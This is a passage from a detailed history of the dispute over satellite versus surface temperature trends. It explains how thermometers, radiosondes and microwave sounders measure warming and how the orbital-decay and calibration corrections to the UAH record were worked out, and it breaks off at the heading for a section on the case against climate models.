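# The satellite temperature discrepancy, the hockey stick dispute and how conflicting climate evidence is settled

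## How thermometers, balloons, satellites and tree rings measure temperature

From 1979 to 1995, surface thermometers showed warming of about 0.13 K per decade, while the satellite record of the lower atmosphere showed cooling of about 0.05 K per decade.

A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius, so the two records disagreed by 0.18 °C per decade. The satellite figure was for the lower part of the troposphere, the layer of air between the ground and a height of 8 to 16 km, depending on latitude. Greenhouse gases should warm the troposphere as well as the ground. Critics used the mismatch to challenge climate models and the reality of human-caused warming, according to *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), a US government assessment by Wigley, Ramaswamy and colleagues. A second dispute began in the same decade over an attempt to estimate the temperatures of the past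 thousand years from tree rings and other natural records.

Both disputes concern very small changes. Surface temperature has risen by roughly 0.15 °C per decade, so comparing it with the temperature of the air above requires knowing each trend to within a few hundredths of a degree per decade, according to Christy, Seidel and colleagues, who wrote the assessment's chapter on instruments. The National Research Council, through which the US National Academies ran expert reviews, noted in *Reconciling Observations of Global Temperature Change* (2000) that thermometers, balloons and satellites were not designed for this. All of these records, including tree rings, depend on adjustments and on some model of how the instrument responds to temperature. For the upper air, the adjustments are sometimes as large as the trend. John Christy, the chapter's lead author, built the first satellite temperature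 record with Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH).

### Stations and ships

Over land, the surface record comes from weather stations that measure air temperature 1.5 to 2 metres above the ground. At sea, it comes mainly from water temperatures, which ships and buoys measure within a few metres of the surface. Ships also measure air temperature, but researchers generally keep only the night readings because the sun heats the ship during the day.

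On land, weather stations move, thermometers wear out and get replaced, and towns grow, and often nobody records these changes. At sea, errors come more from how crews measured the temperature. Some hauled up water in buckets, while others measured the water drawn in to cool the engines. Engine intake readings are typically 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than readings from insulated buckets, mostly because the engine room warms the water and partly because evaporation cools the bucket. If a fleet switched from buckets to intakes, the ocean would therefore appear to warm. To remove this error, analysts need to know which method each ship used, but the records from before the 1990s are incomplete.

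Urban warming is the best-known worry. Concrete and buildings keep a growing town warm, especially at night, and a station that once stood in a field may now stand in a suburb. *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* reports that studies of the adjusted records found no detectable urban influence on averages over large areas. Gaps in coverage are harder to deal with. The southern oceans, the polar regions and the interiors of Brazil and Africa have few observations, and a team must either leave those areas blank, which gives them too little weight, or fill them in using data from neighbouring areas. Even so, separate teams get similar surface trends over areas the size of a continent or larger. Christy and colleagues judged that the global surface record of recent decades is accurate to a few hundredths of a degree per decade, but that the upper-air records were not.

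### Anomalies, trends and short records

Climatologists usually average anomalies rather than raw temperatures. An anomaly is the difference between a reading and the normal for that place and time of year over a reference period. Suppose a region has one station on a mountain, at 5 °C, and one in a valley, at 15 °C. If the mountain station closes, the average raw temperature rises by 5 degrees even though the weather has not changed. The average anomaly stays the same if both stations had the same anomaly. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) gives that month's lower-tropospheric temperature as an anomaly of +0.53 °C from the 1991 to 2020 mean.

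A linear trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits a series of anomalies, where "best" means that the squares of the misfits add up to the smallest possible sum. With Tₜ for the anomaly in month t, t̄ for the middle of the record and Σ for a sum over all months, the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)Tₜ / Σ(t − t̄)²

Months far from the middle of the record affect the slope most, so one unusually warm year at the end of a short record can tilt the whole line. The slope's reliability depends on the scatter and the length of the record. It is usually measured by the standard error, which is the typical distance of the points from the line divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)². For evenly spaced data, that sum grows with the cube of the record's length, so doubling the length with the same scatter reduces the standard error to about a third.

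The formula assumes that each month is independent of the others, but warm months tend to follow warm months. Wigley's statistical appendix to *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* therefore replaces the number of months, n, with a smaller effective number, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between one month's misfit and the next. If r were 0.8, the 204 months from 1979 to 1995 would count as about 23 independent ones, and the standard error would roughly triple.

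Over those seventeen years the surface and satellite records diverged by about 0.3 °C, which is similar in size to natural temperature swings. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1983 and 1998 a few tenths of a degree warmer than the average for the period, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo made 1992 and 1993 a few tenths cooler. But these swings don't explain the disagreement by their size alone, because an El Niño appears in both records. The right test is to subtract one record from the other and fit a trend to the difference. This cancels much of the shared noise, but not all of it, because El Niños and eruptions change the temperature more aloft than at the ground. The National Research Council concluded from model simulations that natural variability could account for an appreciable fraction of a 20-year gap.

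### Balloons

A radiosonde is a small package of instruments that hangs from a weather balloon. As the balloon climbs, an electrical thermometer measures the air temperature and a transmitter radios the readings to the ground. About 1,000 stations launch radiosondes once or twice a day, and many have done so since the late 1950s or 1960s, so the balloon record starts well before the satellite record. It is also more detailed, with a separate temperature for each height. But the stations cluster on the northern continents, and most of the ocean has none.

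Weather services treat radiosondes as expendable, so they can easily switch to a new model, and each switch can cause an artificial jump in the temperature record. Sunlight causes the largest jumps. High in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, direct sun can heat the sensor several degrees above the air temperature, and designs differ in how they handle this. When stations in Australia and the United States switched to the Vaisala RS-80, their processed stratospheric temperatures dropped by 1 to 3 °C, although the stratosphere itself had not changed. Christy (2003) found that even a slight instrument change in 1997 had caused a break in the US balloon data.

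An analyst who knows the date of a change can try to remove the step it caused, but documentation for the early decades is sparse. Many archives also hold only processed temperatures rather than raw readings, so it is difficult to undo any correction, right or wrong, that a weather service applied.

### Microwaves from oxygen

The Microwave Sounding Unit (MSU), which US weather satellites carried from late 1978, measures air temperature indirectly, by detecting microwaves that oxygen molecules emit. Warm oxygen emits more strongly than cold oxygen, and oxygen makes up a nearly constant share of the air, so the strength of the signal can be used to estimate temperature. The Advanced MSU (AMSU) has made the same kind of measurement since 1998.

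The difficulty is to know what height the radiation came from. Microwaves from air near the ground have to pass through all the oxygen above, which absorbs some of them and adds its own. Air at great height lets nearly everything through, but it is so thin that it emits very little. Most of the signal therefore comes from somewhere in between. The weighting function is the curve that gives each height its share:

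T_B = w·T_surface + ∫ W(z) T(z) dz

Here T_B is the "brightness temperature" that the satellite measures, T(z) is the air temperature at height z, W(z) is the weighting function, and w is the share of the signal that comes from the ground or sea. Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a California company that makes one of the rival satellite records, describes a brightness temperature as the average over a thick layer of air. At frequencies that oxygen absorbs more strongly, W(z) peaks higher up.

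The MSU's second channel measures mid-tropospheric temperature, or TMT, and is most sensitive near 7 km. Between 10 and 15 per cent of its signal comes from the stratosphere, which has cooled by about half a degree per decade, so the channel understates tropospheric warming. If the troposphere warmed by 0.10 °C per decade and the stratosphere cooled by 0.50 °C, the channel would show warming of only 0.04 °C per decade with a 10 per cent stratospheric share, or 0.01 °C with a 15 per cent share.

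Spencer and Christy wanted a cleaner measure, so they combined readings that the same channel took at different angles into the lower-tropospheric temperature, or TLT, which in its original form is most sensitive to air near 3.5 km. The cooling of 0.05 K per decade came from this product. However, Remote Sensing Systems' *Upper Air Temperature* describes TLT as an extrapolation of the channel's measurements to lower heights, and the ground contributes about twice as much to TLT as to TMT. By Christy's figures, the ground contributes 20 per cent of the TLT signal over land and 10 per cent over the ocean.

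### Joining the satellites

A single MSU reading has a random error of about 0.25 °C, but a satellite takes some 30,000 readings a day, so the random error in a daily global average is only around a thousandth of a degree. The larger problem is errors that all the readings share and that change over the years.

No single satellite lasted long enough to supply a climate record. Mears, a scientist at RSS, shows nine MSU instruments in succession, from TIROS-N to NOAA-14, and no two gave exactly the same readings. To join their records, a team calculates the average difference between two satellites' readings while both were flying and subtracts it from the newer satellite's readings. The satellite operators aimed for overlaps of about two years, but twice an instrument failed and the overlap was much shorter.

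An error in joining one satellite's record to the next carries through to all later satellites. If a team gets one offset wrong by 0.1 °C in the middle of a seventeen-year record, all later readings are 0.1 °C too high or too low. This shifts the fitted trend by 0.09 °C per decade, which is half the disagreement that began the dispute.

The satellites' orbits and instruments also change over time. Each satellite should cross the equator at the same local time every day, but the older ones drifted, some from about 1:30 pm to 5 pm. This diurnal drift mixes the daily temperature cycle into the long-term trend. Drag from the thin upper air also lowers the orbit, which changes the angle of view. The instrument calibrates itself against cold space and a warm target on board, but the target's temperature shifts as the sunlight on the spacecraft changes. Christy and colleagues put the adjustments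 at around 0.1 °C per decade for calibration and a few hundredths of a degree per decade for drift.

All of these corrections have to be estimated. To correct for the drift, Spencer and Christy estimated the daily temperature cycle from differences across the width of the satellite's scan. Mears and colleagues found that method too noisy for small areas and instead took the daily cycle from five years of hourly climate model output. Their temperature record therefore depended to a limited extent on a climate model, although people would use the record to test climate models.

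Researchers can check the satellite record against balloon readings. They multiply the balloon's temperature at each height by the satellite's weighting function and add up the results, which gives the temperature the satellite should have measured. The two records come from different instruments with their own possible errors, and their year-to-year peaks and dips match well. The National Research Council took the match as further proof that the fluctuations are real. The match is much weaker support for the trends, because a slow drift of a few hundredths of a degree a year would leave the peaks and dips where they are.

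### Why the ground and the air can warm at different rates

Even perfect instruments would measure different trends at different heights. More carbon dioxide warms the surface and the troposphere and cools the stratosphere. Ozone loss in the stratosphere cools that layer strongly and the troposphere slightly, but has a negligible effect on the ground except at high latitudes. A brighter sun would warm all three, which is one reason scientists look at the vertical pattern to find the cause of a warming. If the surface is warming and the stratosphere is cooling, the trend has to change sign somewhere between them. In the 1990s, the satellite record seemed to show cooling as low as 3.5 km, which was puzzling.

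In the tropics there is a definite expectation, and it runs the other way. Rising air expands and cools. Dry air loses close to 10 °C for every kilometre it climbs. Moist air loses much less, as little as 4 °C in very humid conditions, because its water vapour condenses into cloud and gives off heat. The textbook account in LibreTexts' *Going Up Lapse Rate and Tropopause* puts this as an energy budget. On average in the tropics, the quantity

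m = c_p T + g z + L_v q

stays nearly constant with height. The first term is the heat in the air (c_p is its heat capacity), the second the energy it gains by being lifted (g is gravity), and the third the latent heat in its vapour, with q for the amount of vapour and L_v for the heat each kilogram gives off when it condenses. Now warm the surface. The air there holds more vapour, so m goes up twice over, through T and through q. Near the top of the troposphere almost no vapour is left, and the whole increase has to appear as temperature:

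ΔT aloft ≈ ΔT at the surface + (L_v / c_p) Δq

So the upper air warms more than the surface, an effect climatologists call amplification. It hardly depends on what caused the surface to warm, and both models and observations show it clearly from month to month and year to year, as when an El Niño comes and goes. According to Wigley and colleagues, if the tropical surface really had warmed faster than the air above it for decades, this would conflict with the physical understanding of the climate as well as the models.

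The expected relationship between surface and tropospheric warming is less definite for the globe as a whole than for the tropics. Outside the tropics, winter inversions (warm air lying on top of cold) can isolate the ground from the air above, and large weather systems move heat around in ways that differ from model to model. In the simulations that Wigley and colleagues compared for the period since 1979, the surface warmed faster than the troposphere nearly as often as the reverse. A modest global gap between the two is therefore not a serious problem, and the tropics provide a stricter test.

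### Tree rings and other proxies

Global averages from thermometers begin only around 1860. For earlier centuries researchers use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores that varied with temperature as they formed. Near the cold limit of forests, a warm summer tends to produce a wider or denser ring. To convert rings to temperatures, researchers fit an equation to the years that have both rings and thermometer readings. In the simplest case it is T = a + b·w, where w is ring width. They usually fit it on part of the overlap and test it on the rest, then apply it to older rings to produce a temperature history called a reconstruction. The equation holds only if trees responded to temperature in 1200 as they did in 1950. Rings also vary with rainfall, the age of the tree and crowding by its neighbours. Because of this noise, the equation tends to give estimates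 too close to the average of the years used to fit it, so a reconstruction can make past swings look smaller than they were. Researchers must also decide how to combine hundreds of proxies from around the world. The hockey stick dispute began with one method for this, principal component analysis, which reduces many series to a few shared patterns.

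## 1990 to 1998: a satellite record without warming, and the orbital decay error

In March 1990 *Science* published the first global temperature record from the Microwave Sounding Units, by John Christy and Roy Spencer, who then worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville. The record covered 1979 to 1988. Temperatures varied widely from year to year, but over the decade "we saw no long term warming or cooling trend", Spencer said in a report carried by the Bangor Daily News. The warmest year was 1987, followed by 1988, but Christy noted that the first five years had been warmer on average than the last five. The Deseret News ran the headline *Satellite study shows no global warming*.

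Ten years is a short time for measuring a temperature trend, because with the same scatter, a ten-year trend is more than twice as uncertain as a seventeen-year one. Within a year, Gary and Keihm (1991) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory raised this objection in the same journal. In *Microwave sounding units and global warming*, they tentatively agreed that microwave instruments could track tropospheric temperature. But they thought it would take more than a decade of data to distinguish a trend from natural swings, and they wanted a careful review before anyone read the record as evidence for or against warming.

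### How the lower-tropospheric product works

The MSU's second channel also picks up some radiation from the stratosphere. The 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón warmed the stratosphere near the start of the record, which made the later years look cooler by comparison. In 1992, Part II of Spencer and Christy's *Precision and radiosonde validation of satellite gridpoint temperature anomalies* introduced the lower-tropospheric temperature, TLT, to remove the stratosphere's influence.

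The method uses the fact that the instrument scans from side to side, taking 11 readings on each sweep. Near the edge of the sweep it looks through the air at a slant. The radiation has to cross more oxygen on its way to the satellite, so the part that gets through comes from slightly higher up. Spencer and Christy averaged the four outermost readings (T_L, for "near-limb") and four readings from closer to the middle (T_N, for "near-nadir"), and combined them:

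TLT = T_N + 3(T_N − T_L) = 4T_N − 3T_L

The difference T_N − T_L shows how the lower air differs from the upper air, and adding three times that difference to T_N shifts the estimate to a lower altitude, giving TLT = 4T_N − 3T_L. If the near-nadir readings take 12 per cent of their signal from the stratosphere and the near-limb readings take 16 per cent, the stratosphere's share of TLT is 4 × 12 − 3 × 16 = 0. The height can be roughly estimated in the same way. The two averages are centred only about 1 km apart, so if they are centred at 7 km and 8 km, TLT is centred near 4 × 7 − 3 × 8 = 4 km. Warming that is the same at all heights is unchanged by the formula, because 4 − 3 = 1.

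But no reading comes from 4 km alone. The formula extrapolates from two thick, overlapping layers to a lower one, and it multiplies any error that the two averages don't share. If each average has an independent random error of the same size, the error in TLT is √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large. Random errors largely average out over time, but slow drifts do not. An error that makes only the near-limb readings drift upwards by 0.05 °C per decade lowers the TLT trend by 0.15 °C per decade, which is more than the surface was warming. Spencer and Christy acknowledged in 1992 that the method involved "the magnification of a small difference between two large numbers", but they were referring to the extra noise in monthly values.

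From 1979 to 1990, the new product showed warming of 0.039 °C per decade, compared with 0.022 °C for the second channel alone. Both trends were small, but the lower layer warmed slightly faster than the middle one, as expected after removing the influence of the cooling stratosphere.

### Precision, and agreement with balloons

Two satellites usually flew at the same time, one crossing the equator in the early morning and evening and the other in the early afternoon and at night, so Spencer and Christy could check one instrument against the other. They divided the globe into cells of 2.5 degrees and compared the monthly anomalies in each. They estimated the precision of a single satellite's second channel at better than 0.07 °C in the tropics and 0.15 °C at higher latitudes.

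They also compared TLT with radiosondes. The monthly correlation between a balloon station and the satellite reading above it was about 0.95 at high latitudes but dropped below 0.8 in the tropical west Pacific. Temperatures at Guam vary so little that even a small error lowers the correlation noticeably. The typical mismatch there was only 0.16 °C, compared with about 0.50 °C at continental stations in the far north.

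The global trends agreed too. James Angell of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a record from 63 balloon stations around the world. From 1979 to 1995 it showed the troposphere cooling by 0.05 °C per decade, the same as the satellite record. Balloon thermometers and satellite microwave receivers measure temperature in different ways, so there was no obvious reason for both to be wrong by the same amount. This agreement was the best argument for the satellite record, and the UAH team cited it whenever critics questioned the trend.

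Yet most of these checks could not reveal a slow drift. Only the comparison of long-term trends was directly relevant to the dispute, and it was reliable only if the balloon record was also stable.

By the middle of the decade the satellite trend had turned negative, partly because the eruption of Pinatubo cooled 1992 and 1993, close to the end of the record, and partly because of a correction to the data. The afternoon satellite NOAA-11 had drifted by about three hours and seemed to be warming relative to its neighbours. Christy, Spencer and McNider (1995), in *Reducing Noise in the MSU Daily Lower-Tropospheric Global Temperature Dataset*, removed this apparent warming along with several smaller errors. This lowered the trend up to February 1994 by about 0.03 °C per decade, to −0.058 °C per decade.

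### The record in politics

A global satellite record that showed cooling was very useful to people who doubted global warming. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, later wrote in its *Global Science Report* that Spencer and Christy had dropped "quite a bomb" in 1990. James Hurrell and Kevin Trenberth, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, noted in *Spurious trends in satellite MSU temperatures from merging different satellite records* (1997) that sceptics widely cited the record as evidence against warming. They complained more bluntly in *Difficulties in Obtaining Reliable Temperature Trends* (1998) that some people treated the record as "proof" that the globe was not warming and that the surface thermometers were unreliable.

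The argument for trusting the satellite record over the surface record was that satellites measure nearly the whole planet, while thermometers leave large areas of ocean unmeasured. Hurrell and Trenberth cite an estimate that uneven sampling had added about 0.05 °C per decade to the surface trend since 1979, which would explain less than a third of the gap between the two trends. Wide coverage also doesn't prevent errors from instrument drift, and if the satellite instruments drift, the error affects measurements of the whole planet.

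### Early challenges

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, and his colleagues questioned the agreement between the satellite and balloon records. The satellite average covered the whole globe, while Angell's balloon average came from 63 places. As Hurrell and Trenberth recount, Hansen and Helene Wilson made the comparison fairer in 1993 by using only the satellite readings near those 63 stations. This made the agreement worse, with the satellite record now cooling by 0.1 °C per decade relative to the balloon record. Hansen and Wilson suggested that the closer global match might be accidental. Most of the difference came from the tropics. In 1995 Hansen's group found that the satellite record cooled by 0.42 °C per decade relative to the balloon record at five US-run stations between 10 and 30 degrees north.

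Five stations are a small sample, and Christy and Spencer could fairly point to the many breaks in balloon records, but that reply weakened their own best argument. Dian Gaffen, a NOAA scientist, and colleagues examined 91 tropical stations and found only three with consistent temperature records from 1979 to 1992. Angell also calculated temperature from the thickness of a layer of air, which depends slightly on humidity, so better humidity sensors had added a false cooling of 0.01 to 0.03 °C per decade to his record.

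In *Spurious trends*, Hurrell and Trenberth used sea surface temperatures to predict what the satellites should have measured over the tropics, where air temperature closely follows sea temperature. Sea surface temperatures accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in tropical TLT from 1982 to 1991, but only 61 per cent over the full record from 1979 to 1995. The satellite readings were too warm before 1982 and too cold after 1991.

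Hurrell and Trenberth searched the record statistically for sudden changes and found two, both coinciding with a change of satellite. The readings were 0.23 °C too high before June 1981, when NOAA-7 began its record, and 0.12 °C too low after August 1991, when NOAA-12 replaced NOAA-10. After they allowed for the two jumps, sea temperature accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the readings, and the tropical trend changed from −0.11 to +0.08 °C per decade. Tropical air temperature then varied about 1.3 times as much as the temperature of the sea below, as expected at that height.

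Hurrell and Trenberth explained how a jump could occur. UAH had joined NOAA-10 to NOAA-12 by comparing both with NOAA-11, which had drifted. Two NOAA scientists, Mitchell Goldberg and David Crosby, had instead matched the two morning satellites directly over a three-month overlap, and their version stayed warmer after the change. Hurrell and Trenberth estimated that the noise in TLT was about three times that in the mid-tropospheric product, so the offset between two satellites in the tropics was known only to about 0.1 °C, and an error of that size at one join was enough to distort the trend.

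Some of the support came from a climate model, which Hurrell and Trenberth ran five times with the observed sea temperatures. The model's tropical lower troposphere warmed by 0.09 °C per decade from 1979 to 1994, while the satellites showed a cooling of 0.14 °C per decade. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model and the regression both depend on the assumption that the air follows the sea over decades as it does from year to year, which was one of the things the satellites could test. The balloon record from Alice Springs in central Australia was better evidence because it didn't depend on that assumption, though it came from only one station. In mid-1991 the TLT readings there dropped by about 0.4 °C relative to the balloon readings, although the station reported no change of instrument between 1989 and 1993 and the mid-tropospheric readings showed no such drop.

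The UAH team replied in *Nature* in September 1997. In *How accurate are satellite ‘thermometers’?*, Christy, Spencer and Braswell (1997) called Hurrell and Trenberth's evidence indirect and wrote that their own temperatures had "excellent long-term accuracy". They based this claim on comparisons with weather balloons, so the dispute again depended on the balloon data.

### The falling satellites

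Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of Remote Sensing Systems in California, started with an oddity in the satellite data, which showed TLT in the tropics cooling by 0.17 °C per decade relative to the mid-tropospheric temperature, TMT. "It didn't agree with anything," Wentz told Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. If anything, TLT should have warmed relative to TMT, because about a fifth of its signal came from the surface, which was warming, while part of the TMT signal came from the stratosphere, which was cooling fast. Balloon data showed the lowest air warming slightly relative to the air above, with trends of −0.01, −0.07 and −0.05 °C per decade at heights of 1.4, 3.0 and 5.6 km.

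This oddity was a better starting point than the gap between satellites and thermometers, because TLT and TMT came from the same channel of the same instruments. Bad thermometers, city heat and thin coverage of the oceans could not explain why they differed. Wentz and Schabel went back to the two averages in the formula. In the tropics from 1979 to 1995, the near-nadir readings had warmed by 0.05 °C per decade and the near-limb readings by 0.10 °C. Both were warming, but the extrapolation turned them into a cooling trend: 4 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.10, which matches the reported cooling of 0.11 °C apart from rounding. They still had to find out why the near-limb readings were warming twice as fast.

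The satellites flew at about 850 km and were losing height to air drag. When the sun is active, its ultraviolet radiation heats the upper atmosphere, which swells and increases the drag. Military tracking data showed that the satellites fell by about 2 km a year in the solar maxima of 1979 to 1983 and 1989 to 1992, and by about 0.3 km a year in between. Over 17 years they fell 20 km, an average of 1.2 km a year.

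A lower satellite sees the ground at a steeper angle. Let α be the fixed angle at which the instrument looks away from straight down, h the satellite's height and R the radius of the Earth. The angle θ between the line of sight and the vertical, measured at the ground, is then given by

sin θ = (1 + h/R) sin α

As h falls, so does θ, and it falls most near the edge of the scan, where α is large. The changes were tiny. The near-nadir angle shrank by 0.0049 degrees a year and the near-limb angle by 0.0120 degrees, or about 0.08 and 0.20 degrees over the whole record. But a steeper line of sight crosses less air, so the signal comes from slightly lower down, where it is warmer. Wentz and Schabel calculated that this had added 0.008 °C per decade to the near-nadir readings and 0.052 °C per decade to the near-limb readings. The formula did the rest:

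4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 = −0.124 °C per decade

| | Tropics, 1979–1995 (°C per decade) | Globe, 1979–1995 (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| TLT as UAH reported it | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Correction for orbital decay | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| TLT after the correction | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Surface | +0.10 | +0.13 |

A false warming in the raw readings had thus become a false cooling more than twice as large as the cooling UAH had reported. TMT hardly changed, because it uses the near-nadir readings without multiplying them by four. The gap between the global satellite and surface trends shrank from 0.18 to 0.06 °C per decade.

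The error accumulated from one satellite to the next, even though each new satellite began at its full height. UAH merged the records by matching each new satellite to the old one, which had by then been falling for years. This carried the old satellite's accumulated error over to the new one, which added to the error as it fell.

Wentz and Schabel also checked the timing by comparing the smoothed difference between TLT and TMT with the satellites' loss of altitude, and found a correlation of 0.91. This alone is modest evidence, because any two series that drift steadily in one direction will correlate. It was more telling that TLT cooled relative to TMT during the two solar maxima, when the satellites were dropping fastest. Wentz and Schabel calculated the size of the correction from geometry and microwave physics, without fitting it to the temperature record, and put its uncertainty at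 only 0.01 °C per decade.

Hurrell and Trenberth's two jumps, in June 1981 and August 1991, both fall within the solar maxima, so part of what looked like a sudden step at a change of satellite may have been the effect of a few years of fast descent. Hurrell and Trenberth were right that the tropical cooling was false, but bad joins between satellite records were probably not the whole cause.

### What the correction left open

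Wentz and Schabel advised caution about their figure of +0.07 °C per decade. Christy estimated the error in the TLT trend at ±0.05 °C per decade, with only 80 per cent confidence. Wentz and Schabel had just found one error, and they thought that others still undiscovered might make the true range wider.

If the satellite trend had been wrong by 0.12 °C per decade, Wentz and Schabel had to explain why the uncorrected record matched the balloon data so well. They answered that the comparison had left out the ground, because TLT includes microwaves from the surface while the balloon averages covered only air. When David Parker of the UK Met Office added a surface layer to his balloon data, the trend rose from about −0.05 to −0.02 °C per decade. This still differed from the corrected satellite trend by 0.09 °C per decade. The balloon trend had an error of ±0.10 °C per decade, so the two were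 just about compatible, but the adjusted balloon trend was closer to the old satellite figure than to the new one.

On 13 August, the date of the *Nature* issue, the National Center for Public Policy Research, a Washington think tank, criticized the work in *Study Challenging Validity of Satellite Global Temperature Data Flawed* (1998). It called the work "fatally flawed" on the grounds that balloon measurements had confirmed the satellite record. It also misreported Wentz and Schabel's result as a warming of 0.13 °C per decade, which was the surface trend. Its better objection was that Wentz and Schabel had corrected a false cooling but not the false warming that other factors caused. The next day, Physics World reported in *Global warming confirmed from space* (1998) that orbital decay might explain a discrepancy that had led some politicians to doubt global warming.

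### UAH's two corrections

Wentz and Schabel had sent their findings to Huntsville before publication, and the UAH team accepted them. Christy, Spencer and Braswell (2000), in *MSU Tropospheric Temperatures*, called the finding important and made orbital decay the first correction in a new version of their record, version D. They estimated the effect at slightly under 0.10 °C per decade, compared with Wentz and Schabel's 0.12, mainly because their longer record ran to the end of 1998 and included three years in which the satellites fell very little. They also allowed for latitude, because the effect depends on how quickly air gets colder with height and is therefore strongest in the tropics. NOAA-11's descent, for example, lowered its TLT readings by 0.096 °C there but by only 0.061 °C in the subarctic.

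Correcting for orbital decay alone would have raised the UAH trend for 1979 to 1998 from +0.03 to about +0.13 °C per decade. The published trend in version D was +0.06 because that version also removed false warming, mostly by correcting for the temperature of the instrument.

The MSU calibrates its scale against two known temperatures, those of cold space (2.7 K) and a warm plate on board. Two points would be enough if the instrument's response were linear, but it curves slightly, and the effect of the curve depends on how warm the instrument is. Engineers measured each instrument's curvature in a laboratory before launch, but some instruments behaved differently in orbit. When one of these warmed up, its readings of the Earth came out too high.

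The afternoon satellites warmed as they drifted because they caught more sunlight. The evidence came from NOAA-11 and NOAA-12, which were both operating from 1991. Both measured the same planet, so the difference between their global averages should have stayed constant, apart from noise. Instead, it rose and fell with the temperature of NOAA-11's warm plate, at a correlation of 0.94.

To estimate the effect for each satellite, the team wrote one equation for every day on which two satellites, m and n, were both working:

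ΔT = bias + a_m·W_m − a_n·W_n

Here ΔT is the difference between their global temperatures, W is the temperature of each warm plate, and a is the unknown sensitivity of each instrument. The team had more than 4,000 equations, one for each day, and solved for the values of a that accounted for as much of the differences as possible. For each degree that the instrument warmed, NOAA-11's readings rose by 0.035 °C and NOAA-7's by 0.018 °C. NOAA-9 was the most sensitive, at nearly 0.1 °C.

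The effect is plausible. One of the paper's reviewers calculated from the calibration equations that NOAA-12, with its original laboratory settings, should have an error of about 0.026 °C per degree, and the data gave 0.025. But this correction is less well supported than the one for orbital decay. Anyone with the tracking data can calculate how a 20 km fall changes the angle of view, whereas the sensitivities have to be estimated from the temperature readings themselves, during overlaps that were sometimes short, and they depend on choices such as which overlaps to use. Christy and colleagues left out three overlaps because the plate temperatures explained almost none of the differences there. When they varied the sensitivities by their estimated error, the TMT trend changed by only 0.005 °C per decade. This tested the effect of those errors within their own method, but not what trend a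 different method would give.

The paper doesn't state how much the instrument correction alone changed the TLT trend. Since correcting for orbital decay added about 0.10 °C per decade and the trend rose by only 0.03 overall, the other changes in version D must have lowered it by about 0.07. These included new calibration values for NOAA-12 and a new correction for diurnal drift. The diurnal correction contained a sign error that went unnoticed until 2005, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate describes in *More satellite stuff* (2005).

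Version D also removed the oddity that had prompted Wentz and Schabel's search, because its trends now fell steadily with height. TLT warmed by 0.06 °C per decade and TMT by 0.04, while the stratosphere cooled by 0.49. But UAH produced this pattern partly by lowering the TMT trend from 0.08. Both teams could therefore make the layers consistent with each other and still disagree about how fast the air was warming.

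With the new version, Christy and colleagues also had to explain why version C had agreed with the balloons even though it lacked a correction of 0.10 °C per decade. They traced this to a second error that had hidden the first. In version C they had assumed that NOAA-7 drifted in the same way as NOAA-11, whose false warming came partly from the heated instrument. They therefore took too much warming out of NOAA-7, and they took none out of NOAA-9, which needed it. Both mistakes made 1984 and 1985 look too cold, and a cold spell early in a record tilts the trend upwards. Phil Jones, a British climatologist, and his colleagues had already found those two years suspicious when they compared the satellites with surface data. Hansen had suspected that the match with the balloons was an accident, and for version C he was partly right, though the reason was different from his.

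The team then compared version D with 97 balloon stations, all run by the United States and mostly in North America, and found that the satellite and balloon trends for 1979 to 1994 differed by no more than 0.005 °C per decade. This was their most careful comparison so far, but it gave little evidence about the tropics as a whole, where the disagreement with the surface was greatest. At the 24 stations in their southern group, some of them outside the tropics, the trend was −0.03 °C per decade in the balloon data and −0.05 °C per decade in the satellite data.

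Most of the original gap between the satellites and the surface remained. Version B had shown a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade. Versions C and D each raised the trend by about 0.03 °C per decade, together closing about a third of the gap of 0.18 °C per decade. Wentz and Schabel's correction, applied to version B alone, had closed two-thirds. The El Niño of 1998 changed the trend by more than either version C or version D had. Up to the end of 1997, version D showed a cooling of 0.01 °C per decade, and the El Niño turned that into a warming of 0.06 °C per decade.

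## 1999 to 2006: rival analyses, a wrong sign and biased balloons

In 1999 the National Research Council brought most of the people in the argument together on one panel. It included Spencer and Christy and three of their critics, Frank Wentz, Kevin Trenberth and James Hansen. John Wallace, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, chaired the eleven-member panel. Other members included Dian Gaffen and David Parker, who worked on balloon records, Benjamin Santer, who compared climate models with observations, and Norman Grody, a NOAA scientist who had written an early satellite paper with Spencer and Christy. Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the draft's reviewers.

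A National Research Council panel reported in January 2000 that the surface warming of the previous 20 years was "undoubtedly real". It put the rise from 1979 to 1998 at 0.25 to 0.4 °C for the surface and 0.0 to 0.2 °C for the lower and middle troposphere. Each range came from fitting trends in different ways to different versions of the data. The two ranges don't overlap, and the panel concluded that at least part of the gap was probably real. But it warned that the uncertainty in the trends was almost as large as the gap, partly because scientists had done little to validate the complicated processing of the satellite data.

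The panel found that measurement errors, flaws in the climate models and the shortness of the record could each have contributed to the mismatch between models and observations, but it could not identify any one of them as dominant. Wallace told the Los Angeles Times, in *Global Warming Real, Panel Says*, that the 20 years had included two big volcanic eruptions and the two biggest El Niños on record, so the trends might not be typical.

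Michael Oppenheimer, of the Environmental Defense Fund, told the newspaper that the report "totally deflates" the sceptics' argument. Arthur Robinson, of the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, called it a "political document". Oppenheimer was right about the surface, since Spencer and Christy now agreed with their critics that it was warming fast. But sceptics now had a better argument than before, because the panel also accepted that the air had probably warmed less than the ground, while the models it considered predicted that the air should warm at least as fast.

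### The case against the models

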